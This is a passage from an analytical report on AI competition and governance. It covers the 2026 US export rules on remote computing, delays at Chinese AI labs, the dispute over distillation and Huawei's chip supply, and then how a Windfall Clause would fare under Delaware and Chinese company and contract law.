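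The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre in any country now needs a licence if the centre gives a company with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with), or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also covers chips already in place. A centre that was serving Chinese companies above the limit before the rule has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Hiring somebody else to train the model doesn't avoid the requirement, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes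 License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS regards as likely routes for smuggling. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports.

A limit of 750 chips restricts flagship models most. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on training V3, the model behind its breakthrough. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that would buy 2.8 million chip-hours, which 750 chips could supply in about five months. A company could therefore still train a model that was good by the standards of late 2024 in a data centre just below the limit, but flagship models have grown a great deal since then. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that share work. A developer that rented 700 chips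 in each of ten unconnected data centres might stay within it, and could use the chips to serve customers and run small experiments, but not for one large training run.

Chinese companies have other ways round the rule. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* notes that they may still lease data centres inside the United States, though American cloud companies are unlikely to take the risk. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research suggests that middlemen might lease chips in Japan or Kazakhstan, but the rule covers indirect access in every country, so a middleman would have to hide the customer's identity. BIS could also grant licences, since it has promised to judge applications case by case, but a developer can hardly plan next year's model around that possibility.

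### The delays of November 2026

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. Sources close to the company told Reuters that the new rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot rents its training compute, mostly abroad. If it loses all of its foreign supply, it expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more. One person estimated that Kimi K4 could then slip to the middle of 2027. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which carried the Reuters report, adds that Moonshot had abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and was looking for compute in Europe. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down.

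The new rule can't have caused much of Z.ai's delay so far, because it took effect only 11 days before the end of the month in which GLM-5.5 was due. One of the sources blamed the delay partly on American developers' better defences against copying. The longer delays are forecasts by anonymous insiders, and the forecast for Moonshot assumes that it loses all foreign compute. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week. It has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a quarter of the number planned for GLM-5.5, and Z.ai claims that it performs like models with two to three trillion.

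Longer intervals between releases would increase the gap even if each new model were as good as ever. Suppose a developer's model is $L$ months behind the American frontier on the day of its release, and the next one comes $T$ months later. The lag grows from $L$ to $L + T$ in the meantime, so the average is

$$L + \frac{T}{2}$$

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was between four and five months behind at its release. Moonshot's average lag would be seven or eight months if it released a model every six months, and ten or eleven if it released one every twelve. China's lag would grow less, because other Chinese developers release models in between.

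The most widely quoted forecast is that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. It comes from Ahmed, a journalist at Tom's Hardware, who seems to have extrapolated it from an estimate of three to six months by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. It is best read as an informed guess, and not an especially alarming one, since the American lead had already reached about nine months in April 2026. If the release delays spread beyond Moonshot, the lag could easily exceed nine months for part of 2027.

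### Huawei's chips

Nobody outside Huawei can say with confidence how many AI chips the company makes. It announced new Ascend chips at its annual summit in September but, according to Inc. Russia, gave no details about the limits on production. Outsiders have only partial evidence, such as an estimate by the broker Everbright Securities that Huawei had a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years earlier. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, but this plan is only weak evidence of how many chips Huawei has delivered.

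The signs of scarcity are clearer. Huawei has raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60% and blamed a shortage of components. Xu Zhijun, a senior Huawei executive, admitted that domestic demand far exceeded supply and that the company could send only small test batches abroad, according to 田's article *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」？* in Taiwan's *CommonWealth Magazine*.

Two components limit production. The processors come from SMIC, a state-backed chip factory that can't get the best foreign machines and is expanding slowly. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Downing (2026) found in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company yet makes this memory in volume, though Huawei sells chips that contain it and hasn't named the supplier. CXMT, the leading Chinese candidate, has begun to make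 a version that South Korean firms first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

Forecasts of domestic supply are more optimistic. UBS expects Chinese chipmakers to provide nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Morgan Stanley expects 86%, but not until 2030. But market share is a poor measure of how much compute China will have. If China gets 40 chips from its own factories and 60 from abroad, and the foreign supply falls to 4, the domestic share rises to about 90% even though Chinese factories make no more chips than before. Huawei's plans are more relevant. It intends to release a new generation of chips each year from 2027 to 2029, roughly doubling their power each time, which would make its 2029 chip about eight times as powerful as today's. It also plans to link up to 100,000 chips into one system to make up for the weakness of individual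 chips.

DeepSeek has not finished moving to Huawei's chips. Huawei has stationed engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters in Hangzhou, and the two companies work together on chips and software. But the Inner Mongolia data centre is meant to run models for users, and DeepSeek, like other leading Chinese developers, still trains on Nvidia's chips. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, who calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed for the article, expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks the switch to Chinese chips could leave China less exposed to foreign restrictions in the longer run.

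### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that the first gains some of the second's abilities. Developers everywhere do this with their own models. The dispute is about Chinese companies doing it with American models, against the terms of use and on a very large scale.

On 8 September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. It says the Chinese government probably knew. It describes resellers that hide where requests come from and pools of paid accounts that spread the requests out. The three American agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese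 companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". They also dispute DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure, saying it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Anthropic claims to have traced nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected campaigns.

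The Chinese government rejects the accusations as unfounded and accuses the United States of seeking a monopoly on AI. Moonshot has denied that distillation produced Kimi K3's gains and credits changes to the model's architecture. This does not rule out distillation, because a company could distil and still owe most of its progress to something else. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society calls the American claims "still contested allegations" in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

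If the accusations are right, counts of tokens and exchanges show how much Chinese companies took, but not how much their models improved. The reported delays are more informative. Reuters' sources said that American safeguards had slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot, and that Moonshot had turned to distilling Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to copy. If that is true, Moonshot found distillation useful enough to look for other models to copy, but this doesn't show that it couldn't build competitive models without distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and the agencies want American firms to tighten security, so the claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development needs better evidence than they have published.

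Chan expects the crackdown on distillation to hurt Chinese developers sooner than the loss of rented chips, because distillation mostly helps with post-training, which developers repeat for every minor update. Pre-training runs for flagship models, which depend on chips, are rarer. Distillation also helps a follower much more than a leader, because a developer can't copy a model until it has access to that model. Distillation can therefore help China stay only a few months behind the United States, but is unlikely by itself to put China ahead.

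### Washington's share of the chip sales

The American government has tried to take a share of the revenue from chip sales it allows to China. In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold there in return for export licences. The legal basis was doubtful, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute forbids charging fees for licence applications. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not issued a regulation to carry out the deal, and the deal seems to have raised little or nothing.

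For the H200, the rate rose to 25% and the method of collection changed. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia could have shipped them directly to China. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) explains that they had to pass through the United States, which allowed the government to collect a tariff on them as imports. Trump relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which permits tariffs on imports that threaten national security. A tariff avoids the most obvious objection to a tax on exports, but this is a strange use of the law because the government itself required the chips to enter the country.

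The amount the Treasury collected is uncertain. If all of the $2.4 billion in chips took this route, and customs valued them at their sale price, the tariff for that quarter would be $600 million, or about 0.05% of the yearly profit that would count as a windfall. Shipments have stopped, so tariff revenue won't grow.

The tariff is more interesting as a precedent. It connects two of the five questions about any developer, which state taxes the gains and whether a state can stop the technology from leaving. The United States could charge for the chips because it could also forbid their sale. It took a share of what Chinese companies were willing to pay for AI without taxing a Chinese developer or waiting for one to make a profit. The money went to the American Treasury, as O'Keefe and colleagues would expect of a national tax. China could also prevent the United States from collecting the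 tariff by refusing to let the chips in. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University says China had largely refused to accept them even before Nvidia stopped sending them.

### What would make China first, or third

At a conference in January, Lin guessed that a Chinese company had a 20% chance or less of leapfrogging OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years. His answer was off-the-cuff, and overtaking two companies isn't the same as developing transformative AI, but he knew his own shortage of chips better than most forecasters do. Public statements by people in his position can change quickly. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said at the same conference that the gap might be widening. In June, when Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Claude Fable in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long".

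China's odds of developing transformative AI first would rise most if it had enough Chinese-made chips for long training runs. If a model trained entirely on those chips came as close to the American frontier as Kimi K3 did, that would show that American export rules no longer kept China in second place. A training method that needed far less compute would have a similar effect, unless American developers adopted it too. An interruption at TSMC's factories might also help China, since American developers depend on them and Huawei doesn't. A long pause in American AI development would let Chinese developers catch up, but they would then have no newer American models to copy.

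China would fall to third only if its developers stalled while another country's advanced rapidly. If the French company Mistral improved as fast as the American frontier, it would match Kimi K3's score on Epoch AI's index around April 2027, but it would catch China then only if no Chinese developer had released a better model. In Moonshot's worst case, Kimi K4 would come out after that date, so third place is conceivable. However, every other Chinese developer would have to stall too, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stockpiles of Nvidia's chips.

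## An American windfall: the Windfall Clause under Delaware law

If American developers keep their lead, the first AI windfall will probably go to a company incorporated in Delaware, whose company law governs more large American corporations than any other state's. O'Keefe and colleagues concluded that Delaware law allows directors to sign a Windfall Clause. Their argument works well for a company that will probably never earn a windfall, but less well for one that expects to, and that is the kind of company whose signature matters most.

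### What a signatory would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues offer this windfall function as an illustration rather than a finished proposal:

| Profit as a share of GWP | Rate on the profit in this band |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the part of the profit inside its band. In the paper's worked example, a firm makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, about 1.87% of that year's GWP of $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

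| Part of the profit | Amount | Rate | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 0.1% of GWP | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Next 0.9% of GWP | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| The rest | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Total | $5,000 billion | | $488.12 billion |

The firm gives away 9.8% of its profit. A firm that only just reached the windfall threshold of 1% of GWP would give 0.9%, roughly what large American companies already donate, and one that earned 10% of GWP would give 18%. If the profit is $x$% of GWP, with $x$ between 1 and 10, the share of profit owed is

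$$0.2 - \frac{0.191}{x}$$

This reaches 10% when $x$ is 1.91, which is a profit of $2.4 trillion at the IMF's estimate of GWP for 2026. Delaware courts use 10% as a guide to how much a company may give.

Payments would begin when a firm's annual profit reached 0.1% of gross world product, or about $126 billion in 2026. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted small early payments partly because a firm that has paid for several years would struggle to convince a court that it never meant to be bound. Anthropic would owe nothing yet, since The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, before any costs, was $33.24 billion.

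Anthropic's accounts also show how much depends on the definition of profit. The company reported a net loss of $104 billion for those nine months, mostly because of a charge on its convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The charge involved no cash and grew because Anthropic had become more valuable. O'Keefe and colleagues would use the profit reported in a firm's financial statements, so a signatory with similar notes could owe tens of billions less in a year when its prospects had improved. A carefully drafted contract would exclude such charges.

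### The case that directors may sign

Delaware law allows companies to give to charity, but directors must use that power in the company's interest. Chinese company law, by contrast, requires companies to bear social responsibilities. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts defer heavily to directors' decisions, and a benefit to the company that is uncertain or hard to value in money, such as customer goodwill, is enough.

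Gifts must also be "reasonable", which Delaware courts judge by looking to federal tax law, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. The only Delaware case O'Keefe and colleagues found on this point is *Sullivan v. Hammer*, in which shareholders sued over a company's gifts to a museum. One side valued the gifts at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%. The court approved a settlement that included the gifts without deciding which figure was right, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision. This suggests that 10% is not a strict limit, but it is weak support for a gift of $488 billion because the court was approving a settlement rather than ruling on a contested gift.

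A director who works for the charity that receives the money would probably lose the protection of the business judgment rule, but sitting on the charity's board doesn't seem to have that effect. A developer that set up its own body to receive windfall payments would therefore be wise to keep its executives off that body's payroll.

A firm with profits above 1.91% of GWP would owe more than 10% of those profits, so a shareholder could argue that the clause breaks the guideline. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts judge a business decision by what directors could know when they made it. The relevant cost is therefore the expected cost at signing, which is the payments multiplied by the chance that they come due and discounted because they lie far in the future.

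The paper calculates the expected cost for a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion profit, assuming it would then owe $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10% a year, the payments come to $64.9 billion, so a 1% chance of owing them has an expected cost of $649 million. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $414 million on the same basis.

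The sum understates the cost somewhat. O'Keefe and colleagues discount by multiplying by 0.9 for each year, so a dollar due in 41 years counts as $0.9^{41}$, or 1.3 cents. Dividing by 1.1 for each year, the usual method, makes the dollar worth 2 cents and raises the expected cost to $1.08 billion, which a large company could still afford.

*The Windfall Clause* compares the commitment it proposes to stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. In 2005, Facebook gave stock options to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year. He used the options in 2012 and 2013 and gained more than $5.3 billion before tax. The grant was lawful, and nobody in 2005 knew what the options would be worth, although the gain looks absurd as pay for running a $100 million company.

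The analogy depends on when the options were granted. They let Zuckerberg buy shares for six cents each. If Facebook had granted them in 2012, when a share cost $34.03, the options on the 60 million shares he bought that year would have been worth $2 billion on the day of the grant. Facebook could not then have defended the grant by pointing to its value at signing. Options are also pay for work, which is easier to defend than a gift.

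### When the windfall looks likely

The result depends mostly on the 1% chance and the 41-year wait. The next table keeps the yearly payment and the 10% discount rate, applied in the usual way, and changes only the chance and the wait.

| Chance of the windfall | Years until the first payment | Expected cost at signing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41 | $1.1 billion |
| 1% | 10 | $21 billion |
| 10% | 10 | $207 billion |
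| 50% | 5 | $1.7 trillion |

A court's view of whether $207 billion is unreasonable would depend on what it compared the sum with. If it used the firm's current income, as the tax guideline does, hardly any developer could sign the clause. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, so even $1.1 billion would be far above 10% of its income.

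If the court compared expected payments with expected profits, the odds would make no difference, because they multiply both. The firm in the example would promise 9.8% of its windfall profits whether its chance was 1% or 50%. A firm that expected to earn 3% of GWP would promise 13.6%, which exceeds the guideline.

Valuing the promise at signing helps most if the court compares its expected cost with the company's value. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts the company's value at that day's close at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting shares it has yet to issue. An expected cost of $1.1 billion would be less than 0.1% of the lower figure, $207 billion would be 16%, and $1.7 trillion would exceed it.

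The share price is also evidence of the odds of a windfall. A 10% chance of earning $5 trillion a year, starting in ten years, would be worth about $2.1 trillion before tax at the same discount rate. Investors valued all of Anthropic, including its existing business, at less than that, so its directors could argue that a windfall was still unlikely. The company's own documents might weaken that argument. The blogger thezvi analyzes its prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and says that the company's core business plan is AI that builds better AI. A shareholder's lawyer would ask how a company with that plan could call a windfall remote.

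O'Keefe and colleagues concede the main point in an appendix, where they say that agreeing to the clause would not by itself breach directors' duties "unless windfall profits were imminent". A firm close to a windfall would need to show large benefits in return. They suggest several, including easier recruitment, better relations with the public and less risk that a government will seize the firm or tax it heavily. That last benefit would grow with the windfall, since a firm about to earn trillions has more to lose. Still, directors would find it hard to prove that the reduction in political risk was worth $207 billion.

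A public benefit corporation has a better defence. The directors of this type of Delaware company must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors could defend a Windfall Clause as part of that purpose without pretending the cost was small. For a developer that expects to succeed, this defence is probably more useful than the argument from valuation at signing.

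### How a firm could get out of its promise

American courts can enforce some one-sided promises, and they are more willing to do so when the promise is to a charity. The *Restatement of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, doesn't require proof that the charity relied on the promise. Courts in California and New York require that somebody acted on it, but setting up an organisation to receive the money should be enough. But the *Restatement* lets a court limit what the charity recovers "as justice requires", which might matter a great deal when the sum is in the hundreds of billions.

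Shareholders might try to stop the payments once the windfall arrives. A Delaware court can forbid a threatened breach of directors' duties, but it also considers the harm its order would do to outsiders. In 2012 shareholders of the energy company El Paso challenged its sale to Kinder Morgan. The judge thought they would probably win their case but refused the order they wanted, because it would have forced Kinder Morgan into a bargain it had never accepted. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a charity to get the same protection. In the earlier *Revlon* case, a court overrode a buyer's contract, but that buyer had helped the directors shut out a rival bidder. A charity run by the developer's own executives might look less innocent than Kinder Morgan did.

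A firm could try to avoid paying without openly refusing. It could move profits to a subsidiary, though the clause can prevent this by counting the whole group's profits together. It could pay the money out as dividends first, but Delaware companies may pay dividends only from what is left after their debts, including debts under the clause. It could also spend the money. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and a signatory that spent on that scale could keep its profits low for years. American contract law implies a duty to perform in good faith, but a judge would struggle to tell whether the firm was spending to avoid the clause or to build its next model.

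Selling the technology is the most dangerous way around the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a firm would gain nothing by selling at full value, since the clause would apply to the price as profit. But this assumes that the price reflects the coming windfall. If a signatory sold its most promising model for $500 billion in 2026, before outsiders understood what it could do, and the whole price counted as profit, the firm would owe about $3.7 billion, and the buyer could then earn trillions and owe nothing.

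Bridge describes a version in which the original shareholders keep the gain. A majority shareholder believes that one division has an 80% chance of producing a windfall, and few others know this. The company sells the division to a second company, which has not signed the clause, in exchange for shares in that company, then distributes those shares to its own shareholders. To undo the sale, the charity would have to prove what the division was worth at the time and that the buyer had acted in bad faith.

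If the charity can't undo the sale, it must ask for damages. Bridge had at first thought that damages would cover the windfall, but he later concluded that they probably wouldn't. English courts usually value a loss at the date of the breach. When the loss depends on a future event, they estimate the chance of that event, and if they consider it "remote speculation" they award nothing. Suppose the promised payments would be worth $2 trillion today if a windfall were certain. The developer privately puts the chance at 60%, so keeping its promise would cost it $1.2 trillion in expectation. If a sceptical judge puts the chance at 5%, the damages are $100 billion. The developer saves $1.1 trillion by breaking its word, even though it loses the case. (A charity that first asked the court to enforce the contract might have its damages assessed later, when the windfall was easier to see.)

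This exposes a conflict in the legal case for the clause. Directors can sign safely if they record that a windfall is very unlikely, but the company could use the same record to argue for low damages if it broke the promise.

The problem mostly concerns breaches before the windfall, which is when a well-advised firm would breach if it wanted to avoid paying. Once a firm has earned the profit and a payment is overdue, the amount is known and a judge does not need to estimate the odds of a windfall.

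Bridge's proposals are meant to take the valuation away from sceptical judges or to avoid damages altogether. The parties could agree to send the valuation to a panel of experts, though the developer would want sceptics on it. They could also agree in writing that a windfall is not remote speculation, but Bridge thinks a court would probably strike this out as a penalty. The charity should give something in return for the promise, because English courts won't order a firm to carry out a one-sided promise. The contract could name such an order as the main remedy. A judge could ignore this, but it might deter a breach. The developer could also promise shares instead of cash. Courts are more willing to order the delivery of something unique, so a listed company would have to create a special class of shares.

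Bridge was a law student writing about English law, and he advised anyone serious about the clause to consult an experienced barrister. He expected much the same difficulty in other common-law countries, and the American rule that courts may limit the recovery on a promised gift suggests he was right. He thought none of his remedies would stop a determined developer. The promise of shares looks the most useful because the charity can receive them before any windfall, and once it owns them it has no need to sue.

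### What OpenAI and Anthropic have set up

OpenAI's non-profit foundation already owns shares in the company, but it gave up a larger claim on extreme profits to get them. OpenAI began as a non-profit and in 2019 created a business whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the non-profit. O'Keefe and colleagues cited this cap as a precedent for their clause. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap and turned the business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. It announced that the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the corporation. The foundation also received a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Sales of new shares since then have probably reduced its percentage.

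A 26% stake would still be worth more than the Windfall Clause in most cases. After federal tax at 21%, a $5 trillion profit leaves $3.95 trillion for shareholders, and 26% of that is about $1 trillion, twice what the clause would bring. The clause would bring more than the stake only if profits passed about 11% of GWP. The stake also has value even if no windfall ever comes. Under the old cap, however, the foundation's share of the profits would have kept growing as profits rose. OpenAI and its own non-profit agreed to replace the cap, so there was no breach of contract, though an independent charity would have had more reason to refuse.

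Anthropic gives outsiders power over its board but no claim on its profits. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees, with experience in fields such as AI safety and public policy, who have no financial interest in the company. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trust would at first elect one of five directors and later three. The trust now elects four of seven. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust's special share carries no right to profits.

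A second special share gives the seven co-founders a combined 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, leaving 49.9% for buyers of ordinary shares (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). thezvi writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left, which makes replacing the board slow.

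None of these reported terms requires Anthropic to give away any part of a windfall. The most the trust could do for people outside the company is elect directors willing to sign a Windfall Clause.

Anthropic's founders have also pledged 80% of their equity to charity (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). They own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), so the pledge covers about 8% of it. If Anthropic made $5 trillion a year in profit, those shares would entitle charities to about $316 billion a year after tax, or two-thirds of what the clause would bring, provided they kept the shares and their stake wasn't diluted. But a personal pledge doesn't bind the company or its other shareholders, and whether it binds the founders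 depends on its legal form. The Giving Pledge, through which billionaires promise more than half their wealth to charity, is not binding, whereas the Founders Pledge legally commits entrepreneurs to give part of what they receive when they sell their shares.

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) criticises both companies' structures from the investors' side. Fried and Reiter object to "self-appointed mission guardians", whom investors didn't choose and who may sacrifice profits for a mission they interpret themselves. While most critics fear that such guardians will give in to investors, Fried and Reiter fear that they may also go too far, harming both investors and the mission.

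The first example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, Unilever agreed to an independent board that could protect the company's social mission. In 2021 the board announced that it would end sales through its Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the board had wanted. The second example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. He soon returned, most of the directors left, and several safety-minded researchers later left to start possible competitors.

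Fried and Reiter think Anthropic has reduced this risk with a "kill switch" that lets a large enough majority of shareholders remove the guardians, though they admit it also weakens the guardians. Two failures are a small sample, and Ben & Jerry's board worked for about two decades before its dispute with Unilever became public. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes. Their criticism is still a good argument for the Windfall Clause, which fixes in advance how much profit a company gives up instead of letting guardians decide as they go along. Investors therefore know what they are buying, though they may still prefer a rival that hasn't signed.

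### Where the rest of the money would go

The largest public share of an American windfall would go to the US Treasury. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, it would collect $1.05 trillion on a $5 trillion profit. If the firm had signed the clause, its gift of 9.8% of profit would fall just inside the 10% limit for deductions, and the tax would drop to about $950 billion. American taxpayers would in effect pay for about a fifth of the gift, but the Treasury would collect nearly twice as much as the charity. If profits passed 1.91% of gross world product, the firm could not deduct the part of the gift above the limit that year. The actual tax would depend on where the firm recorded its profits, and many shareholders would owe further tax on their dividends.

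Shareholders would keep about $3.6 trillion even after the gift. Amazon and Google would be among the main winners from Anthropic, and their gains would pass to their own shareholders. Each owns at least 7% of the company, a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC also bought shares shortly before the listing. Anyone who can buy shares on the Nasdaq can now own a little of Anthropic, so ownership could spread well beyond the United States, although control will not. OpenAI is still privately held but may list in 2027.

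A charity that wanted to enforce a clause would probably end up in an American court, whatever law the contract named, because the firm's directors and much of its property would be there. Delaware's courts would handle shareholders' complaints about the directors. Those courts have long dealt with contracts worth billions, but never with a defendant whose yearly profit was close to 2% of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the contract should require the firm to pay the charity's legal costs and to give the charity access to any AI the firm could use to win in court.

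The American government could also intervene directly. It already controls chip exports and could require export licences for models too, and it has long used sanctions to block payments to particular countries. If it took over the developer, the Constitution would require it to compensate the shareholders, but the charity's position would be much weaker. A state-owned developer might not aim for profits, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that the windfall function would then need a measure other than profit. The government could also buy the technology instead of seizing it. Bridge names a national government as a plausible buyer, since it can wait longer than private investors for its money back. A sale in good faith, before the windfall, would leave the charity with only its claim for damages.

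## A Chinese windfall: company law and the giving pledges of 2021

Chinese law looks more favorable to a Windfall Clause than Delaware law, because it has long given companies duties beyond earning money for their shareholders. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues pointed to Article 5 of the Company Law, which required companies to behave honestly, accept supervision by the government and the public, and "bear social responsibilities." They called this a promising start but considered the duty aspirational and not enforceable, and they warned that none of them was an expert in Chinese law.

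Article 5 grew out of a political campaign. In 2005 President Hu Jintao set the goal of a "harmonious society", and a year later the Communist Party's Central Committee told governments at every level to strengthen corporate social responsibility. Officials mostly used the campaign to make companies meet or exceed environmental and other regulations. Some local governments also gave donors extra points towards a certificate of social responsibility, and others asked companies to pay for projects run by state-approved organisations.

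### What directors may promise

The National People's Congress' revised *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), which took effect in July 2024, moved the content of the old Article 5 to Articles 19 and 20. Article 20 is more demanding than the old provision because companies must give "full consideration" to employees, consumers, the environment and other public interests. On charity, however, the state only "encourages" companies to take part in public welfare activities.

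Chinese lawyers disagree about how much Article 20 demands. *The Response Path to the Implementation of Corporate Social Responsibility Provisions*, a Chinese law article, argues that it doesn't force companies to pursue the public interest and is only meant to stop them from harming it while they pursue profit. Liu (2023), in *The Promotion of Corporate Social Responsibility in Chinese High-tech Companies*, collected 99 court cases on social responsibility and sorted them by whether they applied the old Article 5 directly or indirectly. But citing a duty of social responsibility in a dispute is a much smaller step than ordering a company to give away a tenth of its profit.

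Chinese law permits large gifts without requiring them, but directors who want to sign a Windfall Clause still owe the company loyalty and diligence, and must act in its best interests with the care of a reasonable manager. Delaware requires gifts to be "reasonable", but the Chinese articles on directors' duties have no such rule and set no ceiling on gifts. They also don't mention a business judgment rule like Delaware's. *The Response Path* argues that Chinese courts should apply that rule when they judge whether directors gave the public interest its due, which suggests that directors can't yet count on it.

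Directors owe their duties to the company itself, which sometimes means balancing shareholders' demands against those of others, according to the China chapter of Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), written by the Chinese firm Han Kun Law Offices. Directors who signed a Windfall Clause could therefore argue that they were complying with Article 20. Shareholders who disagreed could sue on the company's behalf. In a joint stock company, the usual form for firms that plan to list their shares, they must have held at least 1% of the shares for 180 days and must first ask the company's supervisors to bring the case.

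The charity would be fairly safe from such a dispute. Shareholders who think that a board resolution breaks the company's articles of association generally have 60 days to ask a court to cancel it. Even if they succeed, Article 28 of the Company Law preserves the company's legal relationship with anyone who dealt with it in good faith. An American charity would instead depend on a judge weighing its interests, as the Delaware court weighed Kinder Morgan's in the El Paso case. However, a Chinese charity run by the developer's own managers might not count as acting in good faith.

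A developer could also write the promise into its articles of association, which bind the company, its shareholders and its directors. A new board couldn't drop the promise alone, because changing the articles takes more than two-thirds of the shareholders' votes. But the shareholders could drop it, and the charity would have no vote, so this would work better alongside a contract than in place of one.

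All of this applies only to companies established in mainland China. That includes the mainland subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent but not their listed parents in the Cayman Islands. A charity would want signatures from both the parent and the subsidiaries that earn the money.

### Whether the firm could take the promise back

Unlike English law, Chinese law treats a promised gift as a contract even if the recipient gives nothing in return. But Article 658 of the Civil Code, which China Justice Observer publishes in English, usually lets the donor revoke the gift at any time before handing over the property. A developer that signed an ordinary gift contract could therefore cancel it after receiving the windfall.

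Under the same article, a donor can't use this right to revoke a gift contract that a notary has certified, or one that serves the public interest in a way that the law protects, such as relief for disasters, poverty or disability. In both cases the recipient may demand delivery. The National People's Congress' *Charity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) also lets the recipient sue a donor who breaks a donation agreement if the donor made the commitment in public, for instance on television or the internet. The same applies if the agreement is in writing and the money was for poverty relief, disaster relief, or the care of groups such as orphans, the old and the disabled.

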